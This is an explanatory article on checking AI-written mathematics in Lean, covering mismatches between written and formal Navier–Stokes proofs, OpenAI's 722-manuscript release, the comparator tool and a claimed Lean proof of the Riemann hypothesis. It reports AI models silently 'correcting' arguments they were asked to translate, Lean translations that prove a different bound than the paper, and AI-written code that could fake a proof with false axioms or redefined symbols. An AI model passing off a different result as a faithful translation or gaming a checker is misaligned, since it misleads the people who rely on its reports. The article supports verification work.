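The researchers asked the model to write the faulty argument as a Lean proof. The model worked out the correct factors and produced a valid proof, which Lean accepted. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the original argument was right.

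A model can also replace an argument that was already correct. A symmetric matrix A is a square table of real numbers that stays the same when its rows and columns trade places. The trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative. The researchers' written proof showed this by rewriting the trace as the sum of the squares of A's eigenvalues, while GPT-6 Astra's Lean proof used the sum of the squares of A's entries. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), the eigenvalues are 3 and −1, so the written method gives 9 + 1 = 10 and the Lean method gives 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Both proofs are valid, but Lean checked only the one that uses entries.

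### Four derivatives or five

The first mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues describe in the Navier–Stokes proof is in Lemma 8.6, which helps to cancel part of the leftover force. The lemma is about functions of two variables, y₁ and y₂, that repeat with period 1 in each direction. Given a smooth function F of this kind whose average is zero, it finds a function φ such that

(√2 − 1) ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F.

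The proof writes F as a sum of waves, each with a pair of whole-number frequencies k = (k₁, k₂). To get φ, it divides the size of each wave by a constant times

(√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂.

This number is never zero for the waves in the sum, but it can be small. It is about 0.07 for the frequencies (5, −2) and about −0.03 for (12, −5). Dividing by such numbers makes some high-frequency waves much larger, so the proof works only if those waves are very small in F. Bounds on F's derivatives guarantee this, because a high-frequency wave has large derivatives unless it is tiny.

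The written proof bounds φ and its first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the corresponding Lean theorem uses the first m + 5. The difference comes from how the two proofs count powers of |k|, the overall size of the frequency.

| Effect on a wave of frequency k | Written proof | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Taking m derivatives of φ | m | m |
| Dividing by a small number | 1 | 1 |
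| Using the bounds on F's derivatives | −(m + 4) | −(m + 5) |
| Total power of \|k\| | −3 | −4 |

In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite if the total power is below −2, so both methods work. But the Lean bound is weaker, because a function's fifth derivatives can be much larger than its fourth. For a wave that repeats ten times between y₁ = 0 and y₁ = 1, each extra derivative multiplies the size by 20π, or about 63.

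The table also supports the written lemma. Beyond the table, the lemma needs only that dividing adds at most one power of |k|, which follows from a standard fact about how closely fractions can approximate √2. The mismatch therefore doesn't reveal an error. The rest of the proof seems to need only some fixed number of extra derivatives, so five should work as well as four. But this conclusion rests on reading the written argument, since Lean checked a different bound.

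### The pressure-flux bound

The second mismatch concerns a later step. Proving statement C takes more than constructing one flow that blows up, because another flow with the same force and starting conditions might stay smooth forever. The written proof shows that any smooth flow with bounded energy must match the constructed one until time 1, so it would blow up too.

Let w be the difference between the two velocities. The proof shows that the energy of w inside a large ball of radius R goes to zero as R grows. This requires a bound on the effect of pressure near the edge of the ball. In the two bounds below, B measures the size of w, A measures how sharply w varies from place to place, and C is a constant that can differ between the bounds.

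- Written proof: (C/R) × [(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)]
- Lean proof: C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4)]

The final terms agree, but the Lean bound also depends on A, and Bastounis and colleagues point out that one can't recover the written bound from the Lean one. The two proofs use different methods. The written proof cites a standard theorem about Riesz transforms, the operations that recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof needs only an easier case of that theorem, but combines it with an inequality that introduces a derivative of w, which is why its bound depends on A.

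Both bounds are strong enough. The written proof also shows that B is at most a constant times A + 1/R. After substituting this for B, the highest power of A in either bound is A^(3/2), multiplied by 1/R. Viscosity contributes an A² term that acts in the opposite direction and can absorb all the lower powers of A. What remains goes to zero as R grows.

Bastounis and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies at these two places, and it reported each mismatch in a little over three minutes. Confirming the mismatches required careful reading of both proofs, which the researchers describe as highly time-consuming. They expect there are more mismatches, including in OpenAI's proof about the Euler equations, which they have not examined in detail.

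### How far to trust the written proof

Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. The Greek technology site Techmaniacs nevertheless reported that the discrepancies put the validity of OpenAI's proof in doubt. The discrepancies remove a reason for assuming that the written proof is right, but neither of the two examples shows that it is wrong. They also don't cast doubt on the theorem, which Lean has checked.

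A reader who hears that a company has released "a writeup of the proof and a formalization in Lean" could easily think the Lean code checks the writeup. OpenAI could fairly answer that it promised in its repository to formalize the paper's results, not every step of the paper's argument.

The distinction matters most to people who want to use the proof's methods. Anyone who needs only statement C can rely on Lean, but adapting Lemma 8.6 to another equation requires checking the lemma or using the weaker Lean version. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) already builds on OpenAI's flow. It makes another flow stand still in one region and places a tiny copy of OpenAI's flow there. This works because OpenAI's flow stays inside a bounded region. The repository's short summary of the Lean theorem doesn't mention that property, so anyone following this approach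 should confirm that the Lean code proves it too.

Specialists have also begun working through the written argument. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) made the construction of the vortex more readable. In November, Part II did the same for the pulses and corrections. Lei and Ren claim no original mathematics, but they changed some of the steps. For example, they introduce a simpler model to explain the vortex's core and recalculate the pressure once per round of corrections, whereas OpenAI does so several times.

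Like the experts who explained the unit distance proof, Lei and Ren had to reconstruct the argument, so their account is better evidence for the written proof than the Lean check is. But it is the work of only two people, and others will need to check its more than 280 pages. Its main theorem describes a flow that blows up but does not include the step that rules out other solutions, where the pressure-flux bound appears. For that step, readers can rely on the different argument in the Lean proof or check the written one themselves.

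### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of faithful translation. In their summary, such translation is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide, for any computer program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Their argument uses definitions that may not refer to anything. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial with whole-number coefficients and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which setting the polynomial to zero has no solution in natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). It then defines r = 1/(N + 1) and says that, obviously,

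(r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

For the polynomial x² − n, there are solutions when n = 0 and n = 1 but not when n = 2, so N = 2, r = 1/3, and the identity makes sense. For x + y − n, there is always a solution (x = n and y = 0), so N and r don't exist and the identity refers to nothing. A faithful translator should refuse to translate it in that case.

Lean might still accept a translation. The researchers wrote one using `sInf`, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. For x + y − n, the code sets N = 0 and r = 1 without a warning, and Lean confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1. Like the subtraction in the false version of Goldbach's conjecture, this convention lets Lean accept a statement that doesn't match the original text.

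To avoid such mistakes in every case, a translator would need to know whether N exists for any given polynomial. By the theorem, no algorithm can always decide this if the polynomials have n and at least nine other variables. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem showed that polynomial equations with that many variables can represent the behaviour of any computer program.

Even a magic device that solved the halting problem would not be enough. For any n, it could determine whether a search for solutions would ever stop, and so whether a solution exists. But N fails to exist only if there is a solution for every n, and nobody could ask the device infinitely many questions. The researchers get even harder problems, with no upper limit on difficulty, by using definitions with more layers of "there is" and "for every".

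The theorem rules out only a translator that handles every possible input, never makes a mistake and always answers, either with a faithful translation or by saying that none exists. It does not rule out a translator that may also answer "I don't know". Such a translator could, for example, refuse to translate the definition of N until someone proved that N exists. It would sometimes refuse a meaningful definition, but it would not treat a meaningless one as defining a real number.

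The theorem rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts but gives no estimate of how often a good one would fail on ordinary mathematics. No program can decide for every program whether it halts, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. Similarly, a mathematician who defines a number as the smallest with some property normally gives a reason why such a number exists, and Lean can check a formal version of that reason.

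The theorem by Bastounis and colleagues also doesn't explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof, because they involve no undecidable question. Anyone who understands the notation can see that m + 4 is different from m + 5. A more likely cause is the acceptance rule, which counts a different argument as a success if Lean accepts it. Bastounis and colleagues make this point too, and it is a stronger practical warning than their theorem.

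### Checking the translation

Poor translations are already a problem. In May 2026, researchers at Meta announced that they had used AI to translate large parts of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Hales lists the project among the milestones of autoformalization, but Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the results and strongly disagreed. According to the project's paper, it had formalized 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the algebraic geometry results it had proved seemed to be exactly those already in Mathlib.

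Meta's researchers had checked whether the translation was faithful, but mostly by using other AI models. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) describes a pilot study in which translation changed the meaning of a theorem's statement in 19% of cases. A proof contains many statements, any of which could change in the same way.

Dividing the task up can make it easier. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) proposes splitting a written proof into parts and formalizing each one, instead of letting a program search for any proof of the whole theorem. *FaithSieve* (2026) compares each written step with its Lean version. An AI judge scores whether the two are about the same objects, make the same inference and have the same direction of implication, since "A implies B" is different from "B implies A". The system accepts a translation only if the total score and the most important individual scores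 are high enough.

This kind of check could catch the switch from four derivatives to five, but an AI judge can still accept a bad translation, just as AI graders accept bad proofs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) describes a test for bad translations that deliberately changes a number in the written text and checks whether the Lean version changes with it. A model that restores the original number has corrected the text instead of translating it.

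Another option is to write the readable version from the Lean proof, lemma by lemma, as with Erdős Problem 728. Bastounis and colleagues rightly object that someone must still check that the readable version is faithful. But a mathematician who knows Lean can compare one short lemma at a time with its formal counterpart, and Lean has already checked that the formal lemmas fit together.

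## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, four weeks after its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by the same internal model. They include claimed solutions to some of the best-known open problems. Within a day, the company withdrew three of them because of a single sign error. Fewer than half of the 722 came with Lean code, and the three withdrawn manuscripts had none.

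### What OpenAI published

The manuscripts are in a public online repository, sorted into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that this costs very roughly $100 to $1,000, far too little to pay for 10,000 agents like those used for the Navier–Stokes proof.

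Two results did not follow the standard procedure. One proves the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, for a special class of geometric objects. The other concerns the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. A person edited that paper for readability.

By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results (21%) are counterexamples, and a reader may be able to check some of these by direct calculation, as with the Jacobian conjecture. For the rest, someone has to read the argument or check it in Lean.

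OpenAI warned in the repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website. The company promised to fix errors quickly and to keep every earlier version public. A group of mathematicians advising OpenAI, based at the Institute for Advanced Study, had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. Leech and colleagues found prompts and short summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

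Sources give different figures for how much of the release has Lean code.

| Source | Date (2026) | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leech and colleagues | 10 October | 42% | Results with a complete Lean proof |
| Xena | 12 November | About 45% | Manuscripts with some Lean code |
| Xena | 12 November | 290 | Theorems with Lean code |
| Xena | 12 November | About 38 of the 290 | Theorems whose Lean code does not state the paper's main result |

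The two percentages can both be right. The November figure could be higher because "some Lean code" is a looser requirement than a complete proof, or because OpenAI had added more formal versions by then, as it said it would. The most useful number, from the last two rows, is the roughly 252 theorems for which the Lean code at least states the paper's main result. If each belongs to a different manuscript, they cover 35% of the release.

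### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of the results with a formal version is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a colouring puzzle on a network of points and links. Each link has a rule that pairs up the available colours, so that the colour at one end allows exactly one colour at the other. The aim is to satisfy as many rules as possible. For example, if three points are all linked to each other, there are only two colours, and every rule requires the two ends to differ, then any colouring satisfies at most two of the three rules.

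If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. Once you pick a colour for one point, the links force the colours of all the points connected to it. If this leads to a contradiction, you start again with another colour. The method fails when even a few rules have to be broken, because nobody knows in advance which links to ignore.

The conjecture is that for any positive numbers ε and δ, however small, there is some number of colours for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules can be satisfied at once from puzzles in which at most a fraction δ can. A task is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists think no NP-hard task has a fast method.

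This matters because many algorithms find only approximate answers. The Max-Cut problem, for example, is to split the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. An algorithm from 1995 always achieves at least about 87.8% of the best possible number. Earlier work had shown that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, improving on that guarantee by any fixed margin is NP-hard. OpenAI's proof of the conjecture makes this result unconditional. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

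Because Lean has checked the proof, a reader can concentrate on the formal statement, where small changes can make a large difference. If the statement had "for some ε" instead of "for every ε", ε could be 1/2, and researchers had already proved that version in 2018. Leaving the time limit out of the definition of NP-hard would be even worse, because the theorem would become trivial. The definition requires a fast way to convert other problems into colouring puzzles. With unlimited time, the conversion could solve the original problem by brute force and then output a ready-made puzzle of the right kind.

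### One sign error, three withdrawals

On 7 October, OpenAI announced in the repository's change log that it was withdrawing three manuscripts (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had used +1 where −1 was correct, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

One of the affected manuscripts was about Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces, which are a test case for the Hodge conjecture. A single wrong sign can ruin a proof because many arguments rely on two terms cancelling. If a proof needs x − x = 0 but the minus should have been a plus, the sum is 2x, and any step that relies on it being zero is unjustified.

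A reader could easily miss such a mistake, since the incorrect line looks almost the same as the correct one. Lean is much better at catching it, because it rejects a formal calculation in which terms are cancelled incorrectly.

An error in one paper can also undermine the papers that build on it. The release includes a claimed solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether any algorithm can always decide if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the release, and no one had confirmed either by 10 October. If, to use invented numbers, each of the three papers independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be 0.9³, or about 73%.

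Building on a result that Lean has checked is much safer. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta function result, which has a Lean proof that someone outside OpenAI has already rechecked. Those papers could still contain mistakes in how they apply the theorem, but the theorem itself is unlikely to be wrong.

By 10 October OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal in research mathematics, which is reasonable, since mathematicians often correct papers after others read them. But a repair can range from adding a missing assumption to writing a new argument for a central step, so it is hard to judge from the count alone how serious the mistakes were.

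### Outside checks since the release

The most worrying evidence comes from an AI system called OSVerify. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes how one agent proposes possible errors in a proof and another tests whether each error is real. The second step is similar to DeepSeek's meta-verification, described earlier, and should reduce false alarms.

OSVerify's developers want it to reject as many wrong proofs as possible without rejecting more than a fixed share of correct ones. Rejecting more wrong proofs leaves experts with fewer to read. In the first section's invented example, halving the checker's false acceptance rate would cut the number of solutions experts must read for each correct one from about 2.8 to 1.9.

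OSVerify's developers ran it on 11 of OpenAI's preprints from several difficult areas of mathematics. In all 11, it found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports the same result, but its author works with OSVerify's developers, so both accounts come from people with an interest in the system's success. The count also doesn't show how serious the mistakes were, since a mistake can be anything from an easily fixed slip to an error that ruins the main theorem.

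The eleven papers are a small, non-random sample of the release. The developers chose important problems in especially hard areas, where mistakes may be more common. If the sample were random, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of papers in the release with mistakes would be 71.5% to 100%.

The same notes describe a number theory paper that three leading AI systems reviewed over 12 rounds without finding an error. OSVerify then found one and suggested how to fix it. The paper was not part of OpenAI's release, but it shows that a paper can pass many rounds of AI review and still contain an error.

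Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined more of the release, 38 families in all, to find new lemmas, constructions and methods that other mathematicians might reuse. Xie left their validity for later study, so the survey doesn't count as an audit of those families. It does record which results have formal proofs and what each result depends on, which helps readers see how far an error would spread.

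### What the numbers say about errors

OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%. This is a minimum for the share with fatal mistakes, because it includes only manuscripts where someone had found the mistake and OpenAI had acted on it. Most of the manuscripts had probably received little expert attention by then. If readers had checked a tenth of them closely enough to notice a fatal mistake, three withdrawals would suggest about 30 manuscripts with fatal mistakes in total, or 4%. Even that estimate would be very uncertain, because all three withdrawals came from one mistake.

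If the formal statements are right, Lean has checked the main theorem of about 252 manuscripts. The other 470 or so make up 65% of the release, so the counts alone are consistent with anything from 0.4% to 65% of the manuscripts having a main result that is false or unproved. The OSVerify audit doesn't narrow this range, because a paper can contain mistakes and still have a sound main result. The withdrawals don't provide a good estimate either.

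Dividing the release into papers with and without Lean code would help. All three withdrawn manuscripts lacked Lean code, and errors in the remaining papers are probably concentrated among those without it. Some of these papers may be correct and lack a Lean proof only because OpenAI had not finished one. But a wrong paper can never get a Lean proof of its main theorem if the formal statement is accurate, so as OpenAI formalises more of the correct papers, errors should become more common among those left without Lean proofs, even if the error rate for the whole release stays the same.

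None of these percentages measures how reliable the model is on a new problem. The 372 families are about 9% of the 4,000 problems OpenAI tried, and readers can't see what the model did with the other 3,600 or so. If it reported failure on all of them, nearly all the proofs it claimed to have found could be right, but if it claimed a proof for every problem, at most about 9% would be right. The release would look the same in both cases if OpenAI filtered out the bad proofs.

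Google DeepMind's study of 700 Erdős problems is easier to interpret than OpenAI's release because the team also reported the wrong answers its verifier had passed. If OpenAI reported how often its model gave up and how often its finished proofs failed a later check, users would learn much more than they would from a longer list of successes.

### Does the Lean statement match the paper?

In a November post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask before believing that a theorem "is correct because it was checked in Lean". The post is mainly about AI-generated code and uses OpenAI's release as an example. The first question is whether the headline theorem statement, Buzzard's term for the formal sentence that a body of Lean code is meant to prove, matches the ordinary statement of the theorem.

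The faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem described in the first section shows what to look for. It allowed a, b and c to be zero, which made the statement false. A repaired version could look like this:

```
import Mathlib

def FermatStatement : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ,
    0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → 3 ≤ n →
      a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ℕ means the natural numbers. The four conditions before the last line require a, b and c to be positive and n to be at least 3. A reader can compare each condition with the theorem as mathematicians usually state it. The word `def` shows that this code only defines a statement. It contains no proof, so Lean accepting it is no evidence that the theorem is true.

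Suppose someone instead wrote that there is some n of at least 3 for which the equation has no positive solutions. That is much easier to prove, because Fermat's proof for n = 4 would be enough. Lean would accept a proof of it under the name `FermatStatement`, and the only sign of the mistake would be one wrong symbol in the statement.

In OpenAI's release, the mismatch is often larger than one symbol. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all, and OpenAI never claimed it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published the release while some formal versions were still incomplete.

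Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an inequality in algebra open since 1960. The main statement in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture. Buzzard calls this already an impressive achievement, but a reader who saw a "Lean" label next to the paper's title could easily think Lean had checked the whole result.

### Definitions behind a headline statement

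A short statement can be hard to check if it uses terms that Mathlib doesn't define. Every new term needs a definition, and a mistake in any definition changes what the theorem means. So the amount of code a person has to read varies greatly.

| Statement | Code to check, apart from Mathlib |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's result on the Riemann zeta function | Nine lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines |
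| Hodge conjecture (statement only, no proof) | More than 10,000 lines |

The zeta function result is easy to check because it uses Mathlib's own definition of the function. Leech and colleagues point out that this leaves very little room for cheating. The paper is 199 pages long, but a mathematician who knows some Lean could read the formal statement in a few minutes.

The classification of finite simple groups is much harder. A group is a set with an operation that behaves somewhat like addition or multiplication, and simple groups are the basic pieces from which all finite groups are built. Under the classification, every finite simple group either belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

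The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of this theorem. The proof is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. The file with the main statement imports more than 250,000 lines from over 900 other files in the library. Xena estimates that about 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that determine what the statement means. Mathlib doesn't yet have most of the sporadic groups, so Tau Ceti has to define them. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

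Buzzard thinks Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. If the code defined the Monster incorrectly and produced some other group, the real Monster would be a finite simple group missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no valid proof. A proof therefore rules out many possible mistakes in the definitions.

It doesn't rule out all of them. If the definition of one of the infinite families were too broad, the list would include groups that don't belong there, and the statement would be weaker and possibly much easier to prove. In an extreme case, defining a family as "all finite groups" would make the theorem trivial. People who check the definitions should therefore look especially hard for ones that are too broad.

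Mistakes in formal statements are common enough to justify this work. According to Browning and colleagues, the Formal Conjectures library, which Google DeepMind maintains, had 3,604 formal statements in early October and had accepted 511 fixes for statements that did not mean what their writers intended. If each fix was for a different statement, about 14% of the statements needed fixing.

AI models can help find these mistakes. The audit of Browning and colleagues' 50 *Annals of Mathematics* statements, mentioned in the first section, used Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, then Claude again. The team corrected the statements before publishing them, and nobody had reported another such mistake by October. By then, AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 statements, so those 40 are very unlikely to be false as written, although some could still be too weak.

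### How comparator checks a proof

Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles, meaning Lean can process all of it without an error. Compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required a much more powerful computer than Buzzard's own. This can also be risky because AI-generated code could delete a user's files, so Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox.

But code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. It might add a false axiom, or redefine a familiar symbol so that the statement looks right but means something else. It could also use a Lean debugging option to add a "theorem" without the kernel's check. A reader is unlikely to find such a trick by hand in a project with hundreds of thousands of lines.

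Comparator, the tool introduced in the section on the false Collatz disproof, tests whether a submitted proof really proves a statement that a person has already approved. It works as follows:

1. A person writes or reads a short challenge file. It contains the headline statement and any new definitions it needs, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The person also lists the axioms that the proof may use, normally Lean's standard three.
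2. Comparator compiles the challenge and the submitted solution separately, keeping the untrusted solution in a sandbox. It exports both as plain lists of definitions, statements and proofs.
3. It finds the theorem in both lists and confirms that the two statements are identical. It then compares every definition that the statement uses, and every definition that those use, until nothing is left to compare.
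4. It traces which axioms the submitted proof depends on and rejects the proof if any of them is not on the approved list. Since `sorry` counts as an axiom, this also catches unfinished proofs.
5. It gives the exported proof to a fresh copy of Lean's kernel, outside the process that ran the untrusted code. Users can have a second checker, such as nanoda, examine it too.

The false version of Goldbach's conjecture described earlier shows why the third step has to include definitions. Suppose the challenge defines `IsSum p q n` as p + q = n. Someone trying to cheat could keep the same headline statement but redefine the term as p + q − n = 0, which in Lean also holds whenever p + q is less than n. The headline statements would look the same, but comparator would reject the solution because the definitions differ.

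However, comparator would accept the solution if the challenge file itself contained the bad definition, because it can confirm only that the two files agree. Someone still has to read the challenge, which is much less work than reading the proof. For the classification of finite simple groups, it means reading about 5,600 lines instead of the more than 250,000 that the headline file imports.

The Lean code for paper 194 has the same limit. OpenAI's comparator challenge file for it contains the statement of Corollary 5.4. If the solution passes, the corollary is proved, but the proof of Lech's conjecture still depends on the part of the paper that Lean has not checked.

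The second checker is useful because a proof could pass comparator and still be wrong if it exploited a bug in the kernel. Even when the main formal statement matches the paper exactly, the written proof may differ from the formal one, as it does for Navier–Stokes.

By 12 November nobody had systematically asked all of Buzzard's questions about OpenAI's release. He had no reason to expect any of the Lean code to fail, and said nothing was stopping people from running the tests.

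## The Riemann hypothesis proof in 17 million lines of Lean

Buzzard had already tested an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic announced in September 2026. An internal model had written its 13.4 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, even on the 96-core machine that Anthropic lent Buzzard. The code then passed comparator.

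The code follows a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's argument and covers only prime exponents of 17 and above. An earlier formal proof covers a class of primes that includes 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, and Fermat proved the case of exponent 4. Every whole number from 3 upwards is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, so these cases are enough.

Buzzard had been 99.9% sure the human proof was right, and he writes that the formal version tells mathematicians essentially nothing new. Its main value was showing how much mathematics AI could now formalize. Eleven weeks later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which no human had proved. There was no readable paper, so the Lean check was the only strong reason to believe the result.

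### What the hypothesis says

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Here s is a complex number a + bi, where i² = −1 and a is called the real part. The sum has a finite value only if the real part is greater than 1. But there is exactly one way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1 so that it stays differentiable. The function encodes the primes because, wherever the sum is finite, it equals a product with one factor for each prime:

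ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

A zero is a value of s for which ζ(s) = 0. The function has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the others have real part 1/2, which puts them on a single vertical line.

The zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. A standard formula estimates that there are 455,055,615 primes below 10 billion. The true number is 455,052,511, so the formula is off by about 3,100. The hypothesis implies that the error for primes up to x never grows much faster than the square root of x, which is 100,000 when x is 10 billion.

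A single zero off the line would have refuted the hypothesis, and a calculation could have confirmed that zero, as with the Jacobian counterexample. But there are infinitely many zeros, so checking them one by one could not prove the hypothesis. In August 2026 a paper credited to Claude, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, proved that at least two thirds of the zeros lie on the line, but one exception among the rest would still have made the hypothesis false.

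### A proof without a paper

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean archive. The archive contains 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code. The archive also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These relatives of the zeta function are used to study primes that share a remainder, such as 3, 7, 11 and 19, which all leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

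*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) summarizes the note. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea and admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it. The Lean code contains no comments.

Readers soon worked out the general route. Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas of the code, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into three steps:

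1. Prove an upper bound on certain weighted sums over primes. The bound has to hold throughout ranges from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes.
2. Show that a zero with real part greater than 1/2 would contradict this bound, so no such zero exists.
3. Use the zeta function's symmetry. If s is a nontrivial zero, so is 1 − s, and a zero with real part 0.4 would therefore need a partner with real part 0.6. Step 2 rules out the partner, so every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2.

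Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step, which draws on large areas of modern number theory. The atlas project checked the other two steps separately in Lean, assuming the bound.

### The checks

Alpöge's announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. He rejects the cynical explanation of the timing, but outsiders had an obvious reason not to take the company's word for the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the checks that the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran that day using Claude Code.

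Sutherland had compiled all 175,187 files without an error by 16:43 UTC. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University compiled them next. By the following day, dozens of people had compiled the files and obtained the same exported proof. Sutherland also confirmed that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

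The next task was to confirm that the code proved the right statement. Mathlib already had a formal statement of the hypothesis, `RiemannHypothesis`, which is only a few lines long and which Sutherland reproduces in full. It says that a complex number s has real part 1/2, written `s.re = 1 / 2`, if ζ(s) is zero, s is not one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s is not 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point to keep the artificial value from affecting it.

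A reader still has to trust that `riemannZeta` is actually the zeta function. Mathlib contains proofs that it equals the infinite sum when the real part of s is greater than 1 and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties (apart from its value at 1, which the statement ignores), so these proofs confirm the definition. The journal article *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this part of Mathlib, including the formal statement of the hypothesis, 16 months before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit his proof.

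Volunteers put the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar function in con-leche, the checker with a consistency proof, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly.

Sutherland's log also records how far the kernels had got by 22:05 UTC on the first day.

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | Every file, one at a time | Accepted all of them |
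| nanoda | The full exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, latest version | The full exported proof | Accepted in about 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Every file, one at a time | Accepted all, five of them only with a higher step limit |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions supplied with Lean | The full exported proof | Declined, because they did not support one type in the proof |
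| Lean's kernel, ordinary and "paranoid" builds | The full exported proof | Still running |

Having several kernels mattered because, as Maier reports, some of the code skips the checks in Lean's front end. The false Collatz disproof also skipped them. There can be innocent reasons for this, but it leaves the kernels as the only protection against a false proof.

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and proof were correct and expressed "full confidence" in the result. It goes through Buzzard's four questions and answers yes to each test of correctness.

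The certification came slightly before the last checks had finished. It lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had accepted the exported proof, but Maier wrote that the official kernel's runs on the full export had produced no result by the morning of 22 November. The communities may have meant the file-by-file check, which had succeeded, or a run that Maier didn't know about. The kernel stages of comparator were also unfinished, and Buzzard was waiting for them. The unfinished checks were a sensible reason to wait another day or two, but hardly a reason for serious doubt, since nanoda and con-leche had already accepted the whole proof.

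### The 76,000-line version

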